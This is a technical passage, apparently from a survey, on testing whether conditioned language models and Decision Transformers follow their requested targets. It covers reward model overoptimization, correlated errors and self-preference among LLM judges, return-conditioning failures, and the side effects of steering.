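Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured a reversal of this kind in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used reward models, which score responses by how likely people are to prefer them. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human raters and supplied the "gold" score. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, which the researchers used to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model's responses for the proxy's score, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score.

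As the optimization went on, the gold score first rose and then fell, even though the proxy score continued to rise. For best-of-n sampling, the gold score followed

gold score = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen responses depart from the original model's, and α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000. Larger proxies declined more slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall also appears in methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model.

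Gao and colleagues also derive the formula for ρ, with the proxy in place of the labeller. Under its assumptions, the gold score has to rise whenever the proxy score does, so independent normal noise can't explain the decline. They attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike those in the proxy's training data, on which its scores are no longer reliable.

A model conditioned on a target is probably less exposed to this problem, because it imitates labelled text rather than searching for responses that the labeller overrates. It becomes more exposed if a user requests levels above the training range, or if the developer samples responses, scores them with the labeller and retrains the model on them, as in the optional last step of SteerLM. In a footnote, Gao and colleagues propose conditioning a Decision Transformer on different proxy scores and measuring the gold score it achieves at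 each, which would be a target sweep with a separate evaluator.

### Degrees of separation

An evaluator can differ from the labeller in small ways or large ones:

| Evaluator | Shared errors it removes | Shared errors that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, another prompt | Misreadings of one wording of the instructions | Everything the model learned in training |
| Same training, another random seed | Accidents of one training run | Errors from the labels, data and base model |
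| Same base model, other training data | Errors in the first set of labels | Preferences from the base model |
| Another model family | Habits of one developer's data and methods | Errors common to models with similar training text |
| Fixed rule, such as a word count | Learned preferences | Reliance on the same superficial feature |
| Human raters | Errors peculiar to models | Human errors that the labeller learned from ratings |
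| Ground truth, such as a known answer | All errors about the property it defines | None, but few properties have one |

The first few rows offer less separation than one might hope. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested ten judges, made by giving each of five small open-weight models two styles of prompt. It measured how strongly the judges' errors were correlated on 1,133 pairs of responses with trusted answers. Judges with different prompt styles shared as many errors as judges with the same style. Two other judges that differed only in their training seed had an error correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

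Changing the judge's model family helps in some cases. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Preference Leakage*. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each answered 30,000 prompts, and the researchers trained one copy of Mistral 7B on each set of answers. Two judges then compared these student models on public test questions. The leakage score measures how much a student's win rate with its related judge exceeds its average win rate over both judges, as a percentage of that average. If each student won 60% of the time with its related judge and 40% with the other, the score would be 20%.

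| Relation between the judge and the writer of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer fine-tuned on the judge's outputs | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The effect was not universal. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the two writers and judges, the score was close to zero for both of the student models in the study. The result also depended on what the related model contributed. When it only chose the better of two responses, and the researchers trained the student on those choices, leakage fell from 23.6% to 5.2%. That is closer to a labeller's role, so a sweep may suffer less than the larger figures suggest. (The sweep could still suffer more if the labeller also wrote the training texts.)

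The judges couldn't reliably recognize their own students' answers, but a small classifier trained to identify which of three students wrote a response was right 82.4% of the time. In a later test, leakage for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0% when another model rewrote the answers in a different style. Much of what the students inherited therefore seems to have been style, a repeatable bias of the kind b represents.

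Frontier models from different companies still make many of the same mistakes. On 400 pairs, Hossain and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 92% of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. To express this as a number of independent judges, they use

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r),

where n is the number of judges and r the average correlation between their errors. The three frontier judges count as 1.4, and the ten small ones, with r = 0.21, count as 3.5. With r = 0.56, even an unlimited panel would never count as more than 1.8.

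The errors of frontier judges and small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. However, the small models made far more errors than the frontier judges, and were right only 66% of the time on the same pairs with the same style of prompt.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found similar overlap on a larger scale. Across 71 models and 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

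The same study also covers numerical ratings, which are closer to the scores in a sweep. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers subtracted a human rating from each model's rating. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, they estimated by regression that these differences had a correlation of about 0.65. This figure may overstate the models' shared errors, because any mistake in the human rating affects both differences and makes them more alike.

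### Does it matter if a judge favors its own family?

Many studies of language models as judges examine whether models favor their own answers or those of models in the same family. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from practicing doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without knowing who had written them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked it. The difference was largest for GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.94 places, and smallest for Qwen3.8-27B, at 0.32. A review by physicians is still incomplete, so the study can't show which judges are closest to medical opinion.

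Comparing several judges on the same answer helps separate a judge's bias from the quality of the answer. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used four families of open-weight models, and no judge scored its own answers. When they compared how different judges treated the same family's answers, all four families favored their own, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other families made Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look neutral, but this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the families' answers.

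Familiarity may explain some of the family effect. A judge assigned about twice the probability per token to text from its own model family, and accounting for predictability reduced the estimated effect by 61%. The researchers treat this result as descriptive, not as proof that familiarity causes the effect.

Other studies report mixed results. *Play Favorites* (2025) reports that GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favored their own outputs, but Llama 3 8B scored its own too harshly. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Gemma and Llama judges favored smaller models from their own families by 3.8 and 2.6 percentage points, while a Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own family. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent advantage for a judge's own family.

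This kind of favoritism often matters less for a sweep than for a ranking of models, because all the outputs in a sweep come from one model. If the evaluator adds half a point to the score of every output from its own family, the whole curve moves up and the slope doesn't change. The targeting error does change, so the favoritism is more likely to distort claims about accuracy than claims about order.

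The slope changes only if the evaluator's favoritism varies with the target. This could happen if a model from the evaluator's family wrote most of the high-scoring training texts. Outputs at high targets would then be closer to that family's style than outputs at low targets are, and the evaluator would score them higher for it. A tester should therefore worry more about the evaluator's relation to the source of the labels and training texts than about its relation to the model under test.

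### Noise, offsets and compressed scales

An evaluator can also distort a curve even if it shares no errors with the labeller. Random noise with a mean of zero makes the average score at each target less precise but doesn't shift it. In the earlier example with 200 prompts and four samples each, noise that raised the variance among repeated samples from 1 to 3 would increase the standard error of a difference between two targets from 0.084 to 0.110. Near the ends of a bounded scale, however, noise also biases the average. An output that deserves a 4 out of 4 can only be misscored downward, so the average at the top is too low.

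A constant offset in a judge's scores moves the whole curve. An offset can have little effect on how the judge ranks answers. In an extreme example from Ansari and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the other judges did, on a scale from 0 to 5, but still ranked them above 93.7% of the competing answers.

An evaluator with a compressed scale uses only part of the range. If a true difference of one point adds only 0.6 to its scores, a true slope of 0.67 appears as 0.40. Collecting more data makes this estimate more precise but doesn't correct the error. Compression can also affect only one end of the scale. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that its judges tended to give lower scores than human raters, and lists a reluctance to award the top levels as one possible reason. An evaluator that gives a 3 to everything that deserves a 3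 or a 4 would make a straight line flatten at the top.

A judge's own mistakes can make score differences too small, too. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others, the judge overestimated weaker models because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It underestimated models more accurate than itself because it marked their correct answers as wrong where its own answers were wrong. If such a judge scored a sweep of correctness targets, the measured difference between the bottom and top targets could be smaller than the real one.

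Asking the evaluator to score each output several times reveals noise but none of these other problems. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), a study of 21 judges and 541,000 judgments, judges that were highly consistent between repeated runs often still had a strong preference for responses in a particular position. Agreement between judges can also miss these problems. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) treats correlations of 0.78 to 0.90 between its judges as support for its scoring method. However, two of those judges differed by 0.12 on average, and the correlations would also be high if all the judges made the same mistakes.

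The same caution applies when one judge scores both halves of a calibration. Jin and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for both, so their targeting errors are distances on that judge's scale.

### When the evaluator measures something else

An independent evaluator can also produce a shallow curve when the labeller is unbiased and the model does exactly what the target requests. Suppose the evaluator instead measures a related property that rises by only 0.67 for each point of the requested one. Its curve then has a slope of 0.67, the same as in the original example, where the labels were at fault.

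In the HelpSteer2 ratings, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between helpfulness and correctness, but only 0.50 between helpfulness and coherence. On similar texts, an evaluator could therefore confuse helpfulness with correctness without much consequence. But if a tester swept the coherence target and asked the evaluator to score overall helpfulness, the curve could look weak even if the model controlled coherence perfectly. The high correlation between helpfulness and correctness also means that a sweep of helpfulness could succeed while the model changed only correctness.

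Human ratings of some of the outputs can separate these explanations, provided that the raters use the written definition of the target property. With a labeller's slope of 1.00, the main cases are:

| Evaluator's slope | Human slope | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.67 | 0.67 | The labels contain bias |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | The evaluator measures another property or compresses its scale |
| 0.83 | 0.67 | The evaluator shares part of the labeller's bias |

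A few hundred ratings can be enough for this. Suppose people rate 100 outputs at target 0 and 100 at target 4, all from different prompts, and the gap between the human and evaluator scores has a standard deviation of 1 at each target. The difference between the two slopes then has a standard error of √(1/100 + 1/100)/4 = 0.035, which is small enough to tell a slope of 0.67 from one of 0.83. In practice, it is better to spread the ratings over all the target levels and choose the outputs at random within each.

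The tester can also use the human ratings to correct the full sweep:

corrected slope = evaluator's slope on all outputs + (human slope − evaluator's slope on the rated outputs).

If the evaluator's slope is 0.84 on the outputs that people also rated and the human slope on those outputs is 0.66, the evaluator's slope is 0.18 too high. Subtracting 0.18 from the evaluator's slope on all outputs, 0.83, gives a corrected slope of 0.65. Using the evaluator makes the estimate more precise, and the human ratings remove the evaluator's bias as long as those ratings are sound.

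Li and colleagues provide some evidence for correcting scores with separate data. Using human judgments as the standard, they measured how much more often GPT-4 wrongly chose a related model's response than the other response. Adjusting its verdicts with a held-out set lowered this figure from 17.8 to 7.3. Changing the prompt or paraphrasing the responses made the bias slightly worse, even though rewriting had reduced leakage in their other experiment. Kim and colleagues also recommend calibrating each combination of judge and model against known answers.

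Human raters are an imperfect standard. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the two annotators whose work they kept agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues raised agreement on helpfulness from 0.47 to 0.71 by clarifying the guidelines, keeping the three most similar ratings for each response and checking quality. Agreement reached 0.79 after they also removed responses on which raters still differed by more than two points. Some of that improvement comes from removing disagreement, so new raters would probably agree less on the unfiltered outputs of a sweep. Raters can also share a preference for long or confident answers, and a labeller trained on human ratings may have learned it too. Using raters with relevant expertise, or a different group from those who supplied the training ratings, would reduce the overlap between the raters' preferences and the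 labeller's.

Without human ratings, two additional evaluators can still provide some information. The tester has both of them score a sample of the training texts, which already have labels. If M₁ and M₂ are their scores, and the errors of all three scorers are independent of quality and of each other, then

var(q) = cov(L, M₁) · cov(L, M₂) / cov(M₁, M₂).

This works even if the evaluators compress their scales, because the compression factors cancel. In the original example, all three covariances are 1 and the variance of the labels is 1.5, so the estimate of var(q) is 1 and ρ is 1/1.5 = 0.67, the correct value.

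If the two evaluators share an error that raises their covariance from 1 to 1.5, the estimate of ρ drops to 0.44 and the labeller looks worse than it is. Frontier judges' errors are highly correlated, so a language model and a fixed rule may be a better pair than two frontier models. Even with independent errors, the method estimates only what the three scorers have in common. Checking whether that is the property named in the target still requires a rater who applies the property's definition.

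## Why do some curves flatten, bend or reverse?

When people or models score the outputs, a flat curve may reflect a problem with the scoring. In a video game or robot simulation, the program calculates the reward, so the cause lies in the model, its training data or the choice of targets. This makes causes easier to identify in return-conditioned agents, which researchers have tested with target sweeps since 2021.

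### A target that shrinks as the agent earns

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on recorded episodes of play. Each episode becomes a sequence

R₁, s₁, a₁, R₂, s₂, a₂, …

where sᵢ is the state at step i (the game screen, for example), aᵢ is the action and Rᵢ is the return-to-go. In a recording the future is known, so the program can compute Rᵢ by adding up all the rewards from step i to the end. The model learns to predict each action from what comes before it.

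At test time, the user supplies R₁. The model picks an action, the simulator returns a reward and a new state, and the program subtracts the reward from the return-to-go before the model picks again. If the user requests 100 and the agent earns 30, the return-to-go becomes 70. An agent that is ahead of schedule can therefore slow down. A quality label in front of a text is not updated this way as the model writes.

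Chen and colleagues swept the requested return on four Atari games and several simulated robots. They report a high correlation between target and return on every task, and an almost exact match on Pong, HalfCheetah and Walker. On Seaquest, they could request a higher return than the best recorded episode had earned, which they take as a sign that the model can sometimes extrapolate. But the benefit was modest. With a target of about five times the best recorded return, the agent averaged 1,129 points, compared with 969 for the same network trained without any target. The standard deviations over three training runs were 189 and 134, respectively.

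### Where the target gets lost

Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024), in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, wanted an agent with adjustable skill, for example to serve as an opponent for both beginners and experts. They trained a Decision Transformer on recordings of Ant, a four-legged robot, and tracked the return-to-go (the target return minus the reward earned so far) through each episode. It should have ended at zero, but it fell in a nearly straight line to far below zero, whatever the starting value, because the agent kept earning reward at the same rate after it had met its target.

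Their explanation involves attention, the operation by which a transformer combines tokens. Each token's new representation is a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens up to that point. The weights add up to 1, so more weight on one token leaves less for the others. In the first layer, the token that determines the next action put most of its weight on states and very little on returns. These weights fit the agent's behavior, but they are only indirect evidence, because a token with a small weight can still matter if its vector is large.

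Another result from Chen and colleagues may help explain why training might produce this pattern. Their agent did much worse when it saw only the current step instead of the last 30 to 50. They suggest that the history helps the model identify which player's behavior to imitate. If so, the history already shows how skilled the player is, and the return-to-go adds little information.

Tanaka and colleagues removed the returns from the main sequence and fed them back in two ways. In a separate attention step, states and actions attend only to returns, so the returns get all the attention weight. Another step rescales and shifts each state or action by amounts computed from the return-to-go at the same timestep.

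They tested seven equally spaced targets per dataset, from the bottom 5% to the top 5% of recorded returns, and rescaled the returns so that the lowest target is 0 and the highest is 100. On one Ant dataset, the average error fell from 23.2 to 3.5. The paper's introduction gives overall reductions of 54.9% on the robot tasks and 34.4% on Atari, but its results section gives 44.6% and 65.5%. Averaging the published errors gives 45% and 69%, so the introduction seems to report the share of the error that remained. The Atari reduction drops to 49% without the game Qbert, where the Decision Transformer's error was 184, almost twice the whole range of targets.

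On one HalfCheetah dataset, the new design barely changed the error (36.3 against 36.9). An agent that ignored the target and always earned 50 would have had an error of only 28.6, so neither model shows any useful control. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to the extremely uneven distribution of returns. The recordings come from a single agent of middling skill, which presumably earned similar amounts in most episodes.

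### One model, one dataset, three results

The near-exact match on HalfCheetah conflicts with the flat curves that Yang and Zhang found there. The contrast is sharpest on medium-replay, a dataset that records an agent as it learns, up to a medium level of skill. All three studies tested the Decision Transformer on it. Chen and colleagues plotted a curve close to the diagonal. Tanaka and colleagues measured an average error of 7.2, while Yang and Zhang measured 30.9.

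These figures use different scales and targets. Tanaka and colleagues requested only returns that were common in the dataset. Yang and Zhang requested about 125 levels, from the lowest return to an expert's, which is 100 on their scale, and used the same range for every HalfCheetah dataset. Chen and colleagues' best result for the Decision Transformer on this dataset is 36.6, so more than 60% of the targets were probably higher than it could achieve.

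Their measure is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared gap between target and outcome. For targets spread evenly from 0 to 100, we can work out what it would be for two imaginary models with a ceiling of 36.6:

| Model | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| Follows every target up to 36.6, then stays there | 29.1 |
| Decision Transformer, as measured | 30.9 |
| Ignores the target and always scores 36.6 | 31.8 |

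Perfect control within the reachable range and no control would give errors less than 3 points apart. The measured error lies between them, so it is weak evidence of whether the model follows its target. The plotted curves, which Yang and Zhang describe as almost flat, are better evidence.

A ceiling can't explain every difference. On the same dataset, the model of Tanaka and colleagues had an error of 1.8 in their own test and 50.2 in Yang and Zhang's. If the model had hit every target up to 41.3, its top published score, and then leveled off, its error would have been about 26. An error of 50 suggests that its returns reversed, dropping sharply when the targets exceeded anything in the data. A training run that went wrong could also explain the error.

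On a third HalfCheetah dataset, half of the recordings come from the medium agent and half from an expert. Here the Decision Transformer and two of its variants had errors between 17.6 and 19.8. No flat line can have an error below 28.9, so the targets must have had some effect. A curve with a single step from 43 to 93, at the midpoint between them, would have an error of 19.2. The models may therefore have learned two levels of skill with little in between, although other curves would give the same error. These errors would be much easier to interpret if papers also reported the error of the best flat line and the model's top score.

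### A penalty for the wrong order

Yang and Zhang's own method, Q-Align DT, trains the model to respect the order of the targets. It uses a critic, a second network that predicts how much reward will follow if the agent takes action a in state s. This prediction is written Q(s, a). Training on a stretch of recorded play goes as follows:

1. The model reads the stretch with its true returns-to-go and proposes an action a at each step.
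2. The program draws a random number δ, adds it to every return-to-go in the stretch, and has the model propose actions again. Call the new action a′.
3. The critic rates both actions.
4. If δ is positive, a′ should have the higher rating, and if δ is negative, the lower one. The penalty is zero when the order is right and |Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)| when it is wrong.
5. The program multiplies the penalty by a weight and adds it to the usual loss for imitating the recordings. It treats Q(s, a) as fixed, so the penalty corrects only the shifted action.

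Suppose δ is 5,000 and the ratings are 300 for a and 280 for a′, so the penalty is 20. If a′ were rated 301, the penalty would be zero, even though a much larger request had raised the predicted reward by only 1. The penalty therefore enforces only monotonicity, and the model has to learn the size of the response from the recordings. The random shifts were also very large, with a standard deviation of 15,000 on HalfCheetah, more than the difference between the lowest return and an expert's.

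Yang and Zhang also tried rewarding the model for widening gaps that already had the right sign. The agents then performed far worse on two of three robots. On Walker, the score fell from 95.1 to 14.3. The researchers suggest that this version pushed actions into regions where the critic's ratings were unreliable.

The published penalty worked much better. Across nine datasets, the average error fell from 21.4 for the Decision Transformer to 12.8 with the penalty alone, 19.3 with a change to the network alone, and 9.0 with both. But Tanaka and colleagues' model was more accurate on two of the three datasets for Hopper, a one-legged robot. Some of the gain comes from a wider reachable range. On the HalfCheetah dataset from the medium agent, Q-Align DT raised the top score from 42.6 to 65.3 and cut the error from 29.2 to 12.4. Perfect control up to those top scores would still leave errors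 of 25.1 and 11.8, so much of the improvement could come from the higher top score.

When Yang and Zhang stopped updating the critic after its initial training, agents given low return-to-go targets fell over within the first few steps. Their returns stayed near zero until the target passed a threshold, then jumped. An agent has to stay upright to run slowly, so meeting a low target requires a particular kind of mediocre run. Yang and Zhang suspect that the critic gave poor guidance because many different behaviors lead to low returns and have similar values.

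Training that penalizes every reversal also changes what a test of order can show, because an ordered curve is then mainly a sign that the training worked. The critic supplied the penalty and the simulator supplied the test scores, so the test was at least not circular. But the critic and the simulator can disagree. The rank correlation between the critic's predictions and the actual returns was 0.94 on a Hopper dataset but 0.26 in one maze task with sparse rewards. A model could incur no penalty from such a critic while its actual returns stayed out of order. If a developer trains a language model this way, with a reward model as the critic, the sweep needs an evaluator other than that reward model.

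A test of something the penalty did not target is more convincing. Yang and Zhang gave the HalfCheetah agent a new task, running at a requested speed between 0 and 3, and controlled it only through the return-to-go. They found suitable returns for the slowest and fastest speeds by trial and interpolated for the rest. Over 200 steps, the agent lost 142 points, while the Decision Transformer lost 765. The agent's speed was therefore off by no more than about 0.7 on average.

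### Rare outcomes and lucky ones

Return conditioning has some theoretical support. Yang and Zhang restate a theorem by Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) for a model trained on unlimited data:

target − average return ≤ ε · (1/α + 2) · H².

H is the number of steps in an episode. α measures coverage and is a lower bound on the probability that the recorded behavior earns the target return from each starting state. ε measures randomness and is the largest probability that an action leads to a different reward or next state than a fixed rule would predict.

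With ten steps per episode, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.001, the average shortfall is at most 1.2 if a tenth of the episodes earn the target return. If one in a thousand does, the bound is 100, which guarantees nothing because the agent can't earn more than 10. With ε = 0, the bound is zero in both cases, so rare outcomes are harmless in a fully predictable world with unlimited data. With limited data, the bound gains a term that also grows as α shrinks. That term falls only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

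The theorem covers only shortfalls, so it does not rule out overshooting a low target, as the Ant agent did. It also does not apply to targets beyond the recorded range, where α is zero.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, credits Paster and colleagues (2022), among others, with observing that a model told to earn a very high return may "count on luck". For example, suppose a gamble has two actions. The safe action always returns 5. The risky one returns 10 with a probability of 20% and otherwise nothing, so its average is 2. In the recordings, players chose each action half the time.

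| Declared target | Recorded action behind that payoff | Model's action | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Always risky | Risky | 2 |
| 5 | Always safe | Safe | 5 |
| 10 | Always risky | Risky | 2 |

The curve rises from 2 to 5 and then falls back to 2. More data would not help, because the model has already learned the recordings perfectly and a payoff of 10 occurs in a tenth of the episodes. The players who won 10 were lucky, and when the model copies their choice it gets that action's average payoff, which is 2. If the labels gave the average payoff of the chosen action instead, the data would contain only the levels 2 and 5, which is the range the model can actually reach on average.

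Russo describes a similar reversal with 100 actions. One is reliable and pays about 0.9 on average. The other 99 average 0.5, but their payoffs are often close to 0 or 1. The recorded player picks at random, and the model imitates only the choices that paid more than some threshold. If all 99 volatile actions have the same typical spread, a threshold of 0.8 makes the model pick the reliable action roughly 3% of the time, three times as often as the recorded player. Raising the threshold to 0.99 lowers this to about 0.2%, below the recorded player's 1%, because the volatile actions reach such extreme payoffs more often than the reliable one does.

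### When choices hardly matter

A curve can also be flat because nothing in the data made much difference. Russo analyses success conditioning, in which the model imitates only the actions that led to success. For a single decision, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of action a as

new probability of a = old probability of a · Q(a) / V,

where Q(a) is now the success rate after action a and V is the overall success rate. The success rate then rises by Var(Q)/V, where Var(Q) is the variance of Q(a) across the recorded choices. This can't be negative, so exact success conditioning never makes the agent worse. Russo proves that this also holds for tasks with many steps.

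But the gain can be tiny. In Russo's example, two actions succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time, and the recorded player picks them equally often. The model picks the better one 50.5% of the time, which raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%. Always picking the better action would raise it to 50.5%.

We can turn this into a sweep with two levels by also asking the model to fail. The same calculation gives

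success rate when told to succeed − success rate when told to fail = Var(Q) / (V(1 − V)).

The denominator is the total variance of the outcome, so the right side is the share of that variance that comes from the choice of action, and the rest comes from luck. In Russo's example, the share is 0.0001. With success rates of 20% and 80%, it is 0.36, and the sweep runs from 32% to 68%, which is still only part of the 20% to 80% range that the two actions offer. This share plays the same role as the fraction ρ did for label errors.

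### What carries over to text

Text generation involves less luck than gambling. Russo points out that it is deterministic in the relevant sense, because adding a given token to a given text always produces the same new text. If a fixed rule scores the texts, a model that has learned the labelled data exactly will produce texts with the requested score, provided that the data contain some. Luck matters again when the score depends on something outside the text, such as whether a customer bought something after reading a message, or what a single inconsistent rater thought of it.

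Poor coverage is a more common problem, because few developers collect text at every level. In the HelpSteer2 data, which Wang and colleagues rated from 0 to 4, coherence has a mean of 3.64 and a standard deviation of 0.65. A coherence target of 0 is more than five standard deviations below the mean, so the model has very few incoherent texts to learn from. In the original HelpSteer data, a complexity target of 4 is about three standard deviations above the mean, which may be one reason the complexity sweep on that data changed the reading level so little. A developer can add examples at rare levels. Wang and colleagues did something similar for HelpSteer2 when they used SteerLM models with randomly chosen labels to write some of the responses.

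Language models can also ignore their target tokens, and the training loss does little to prevent it. On average, conditioning on the target can lower the total loss on a response by at most the entropy of the target given the prompt, which measures how uncertain the target is before the response is seen. For ten equally likely levels, this entropy is ln 10, or about 2.3. If a 200-token response has a loss of 1 per token (an invented but plausible figure), its total loss is 200, so even perfect use of the target would lower the loss by only about 1%.

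The target reduces the loss even less if the prompt already hints at the level. If the prompt leaves only two equally likely levels, the target can reduce the loss by at most ln 2 ≈ 0.7. If the prompt fully determines the level, the model can reach the lowest possible loss without using the target. The headline data had a mild version of this problem because the article often revealed the length category. The opening of a text can also reveal its level, as the agent's history does.

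A small excess in loss can nevertheless mean a large failure of control. For success conditioning on text, Russo proves that

difference in success rate ≤ √(Δ/2),

where Δ is how far the model's total loss on a successful text exceeds the lowest possible value, on average. With an excess of only 0.001 per token over 200 tokens, Δ is 0.2, and the success rate could be up to 32 percentage points away from that of the exact solution. This is an upper limit, and the actual difference may be much smaller. Still, a developer who sees a training loss within 0.1% of the optimum can't conclude that the model follows its labels.

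Later training may flatten a steep curve. Yang and Zhang tested two agents whose training also pushed them towards actions with the highest predicted reward, and found that they tended to earn high returns whatever the target. One had an error of 63.7 on a Walker dataset, worse than the 57.7 an agent would get by always scoring 100. A language model that first learns its labels and is then trained for maximum reward could also become less responsive to its target. The agent results do not show whether this happens, but a tester can find out by running the same sweep before and after the reward training.

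### Bringing the scores into training

SteerLM's main training step uses only existing text. Wang and colleagues extended the method in SteerLM 2.0, which uses a reward model's predictions during training. Their stated aim is to train models to follow complex instructions with several requirements.

Their reward model predicts a separate score for each of the five HelpSteer attributes, and they trained it to minimize the squared difference between these scores and the human ratings. Many reward models learn only which of two responses people prefer, and can end up scoring responses higher for being longer. A model that has to predict verbosity separately is better able to distinguish length from helpfulness, which matters when a user requests both high helpfulness and low verbosity.

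Bayes' rule, which turned a conditioned model into a classifier, also shows how far a scorer can help. A model that follows target t exactly should write response y with a probability proportional to

p(y | x) · p(t | x, y),

where the first factor comes from a model without labels, and a scorer can estimate the second for any response, including a new one. Suppose the model without labels gives a good answer (worth 8) 1% of the time, an ordinary one (worth 5) 98% of the time, and a poor one 1% of the time. The scorer assigns a score of 8 to 90% of good answers, 5% of ordinary ones and no poor ones. At target 8, the exact solution gives a good answer only 16% of the time, and the average quality is 5.5. If the scorer makes that mistake on only 0.1% of ordinary answers, the share of good answers rises to 90% and the average quality to 7.7. As with the labeller that occasionally overrated texts,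 false high scores do the most damage where good answers are rare.

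## What else changes when the target changes?

SteerLM 2.0's reward model scores verbosity and helpfulness separately so that training doesn't confuse them. A test needs the same separation, because a curve for the requested property says nothing about any other. In this invented sweep of formality, the tester also counts words and checks whether each answer addresses the question:

| Declared formality | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
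|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realized formality | 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Average words | 110 | 112 | 115 | 160 | 240 |
| Answers that address the question | 97% | 97% | 96% | 95% | 78% |

The formality curve is almost perfect, with a targeting error of 0.06. But the answers at target 4 are more than twice as long as those at target 0, and more than a fifth of them don't address the question. These are side effects, or changes in properties other than the one the declared target specifies. Length starts to rise at target 3 and relevance drops only at target 4, so each property needs its own curve over the same sweep. A single quality score could stay level throughout if the evaluator rewards length as much as it penalizes irrelevance.

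The properties to track depend on the target, but length, relevance and coherence are nearly always worth including (Jin and colleagues checked coherence in their persona study). A sweep of toxicity should also count refusals. Tracking meaning matters most when a model edits someone else's text. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) gave models human-written essays with expert feedback and asked only for grammar edits, but the models still changed the meaning significantly.

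Strong activation steering has a similar problem. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at normal strength failed on about a quarter of the prompts. Much stronger steering almost always shifted the study's main measure, but the text often became incoherent or drifted off topic. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) likewise found that some steering methods could not gain control without noticeably weakening the model's other abilities.

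To show that length stays the same, the tester can run an equivalence test with a band of, say, ten words per target level. The slopes of individual prompts matter too, because answers to some prompts could get longer as the target rises while others get shorter, and the changes could cancel out.

### Splitting the error into two parts

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025), in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, measured side effects in a rewriting task, where the original text shows what "no change" would mean. They used four rule-based measures:

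- Reading difficulty is the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which equals 0.39 × words per sentence + 11.8 × syllables per word − 15.59.
- Formality depends on parts of speech. Nouns, adjectives, prepositions and articles raise it, while pronouns, verbs, adverbs and interjections lower it.
- Lexical diversity is the average length of a stretch of text before repeated words push the share of distinct words below a threshold.
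- Length is the number of words.

The researchers scored 8,303 news articles, Reddit posts, book passages and plot summaries on each of the four measures, then rescaled the middle 95% of the scores to run from 0 to 1. A reading difficulty of 0 is grade 2.8, for example, and a difficulty of 1 is grade 12.9. Each text is then a point with four coordinates. The test paired each of 64 source texts with 32 goals, for a total of 2,048 requests. Each goal differed from its source text by between 0.1 and 0.7 in three randomly chosen coordinates and had the same value for the fourth.

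The prompt expressed each goal in words, such as "slightly more formal" for a change below 0.2 and "much more formal" for one above 0.5. Because each phrase covers a range of values, Chang and colleagues grouped the requested and realized values into the same ranges before computing errors.

Let a be the requested change (the target minus the source) and b the actual change (the output minus the source). Then

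steering error = |a − b|

miscalibration = |(a − b) · a| / |a|²

orthogonality = |(a − b)⊥| / |b|.

The bars denote the length of a vector or the absolute value of a number. The dot product multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results, and ⊥ marks the part of the error perpendicular to the requested change. Miscalibration is the error along the requested direction, as a fraction of the requested change. Orthogonality is the perpendicular error as a fraction of the actual change. The requested change has no perpendicular part, so all of that error comes from the output, and orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual changes.

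Suppose a source text has a difficulty of 0.3 and a formality of 0.3. The user wants it harder by 0.4 (about four school grades) and equally formal, so the target is (0.7, 0.3). If the output lands at (0.6, 0.6), then a = (0.4, 0), b = (0.3, 0.3) and the error is (0.1, −0.3). The steering error is √(0.01 + 0.09) = 0.32, the miscalibration 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and the orthogonality 0.3/√0.18 = 0.71. Other outputs give different combinations:

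| Output (difficulty, formality) | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.6) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.60 |
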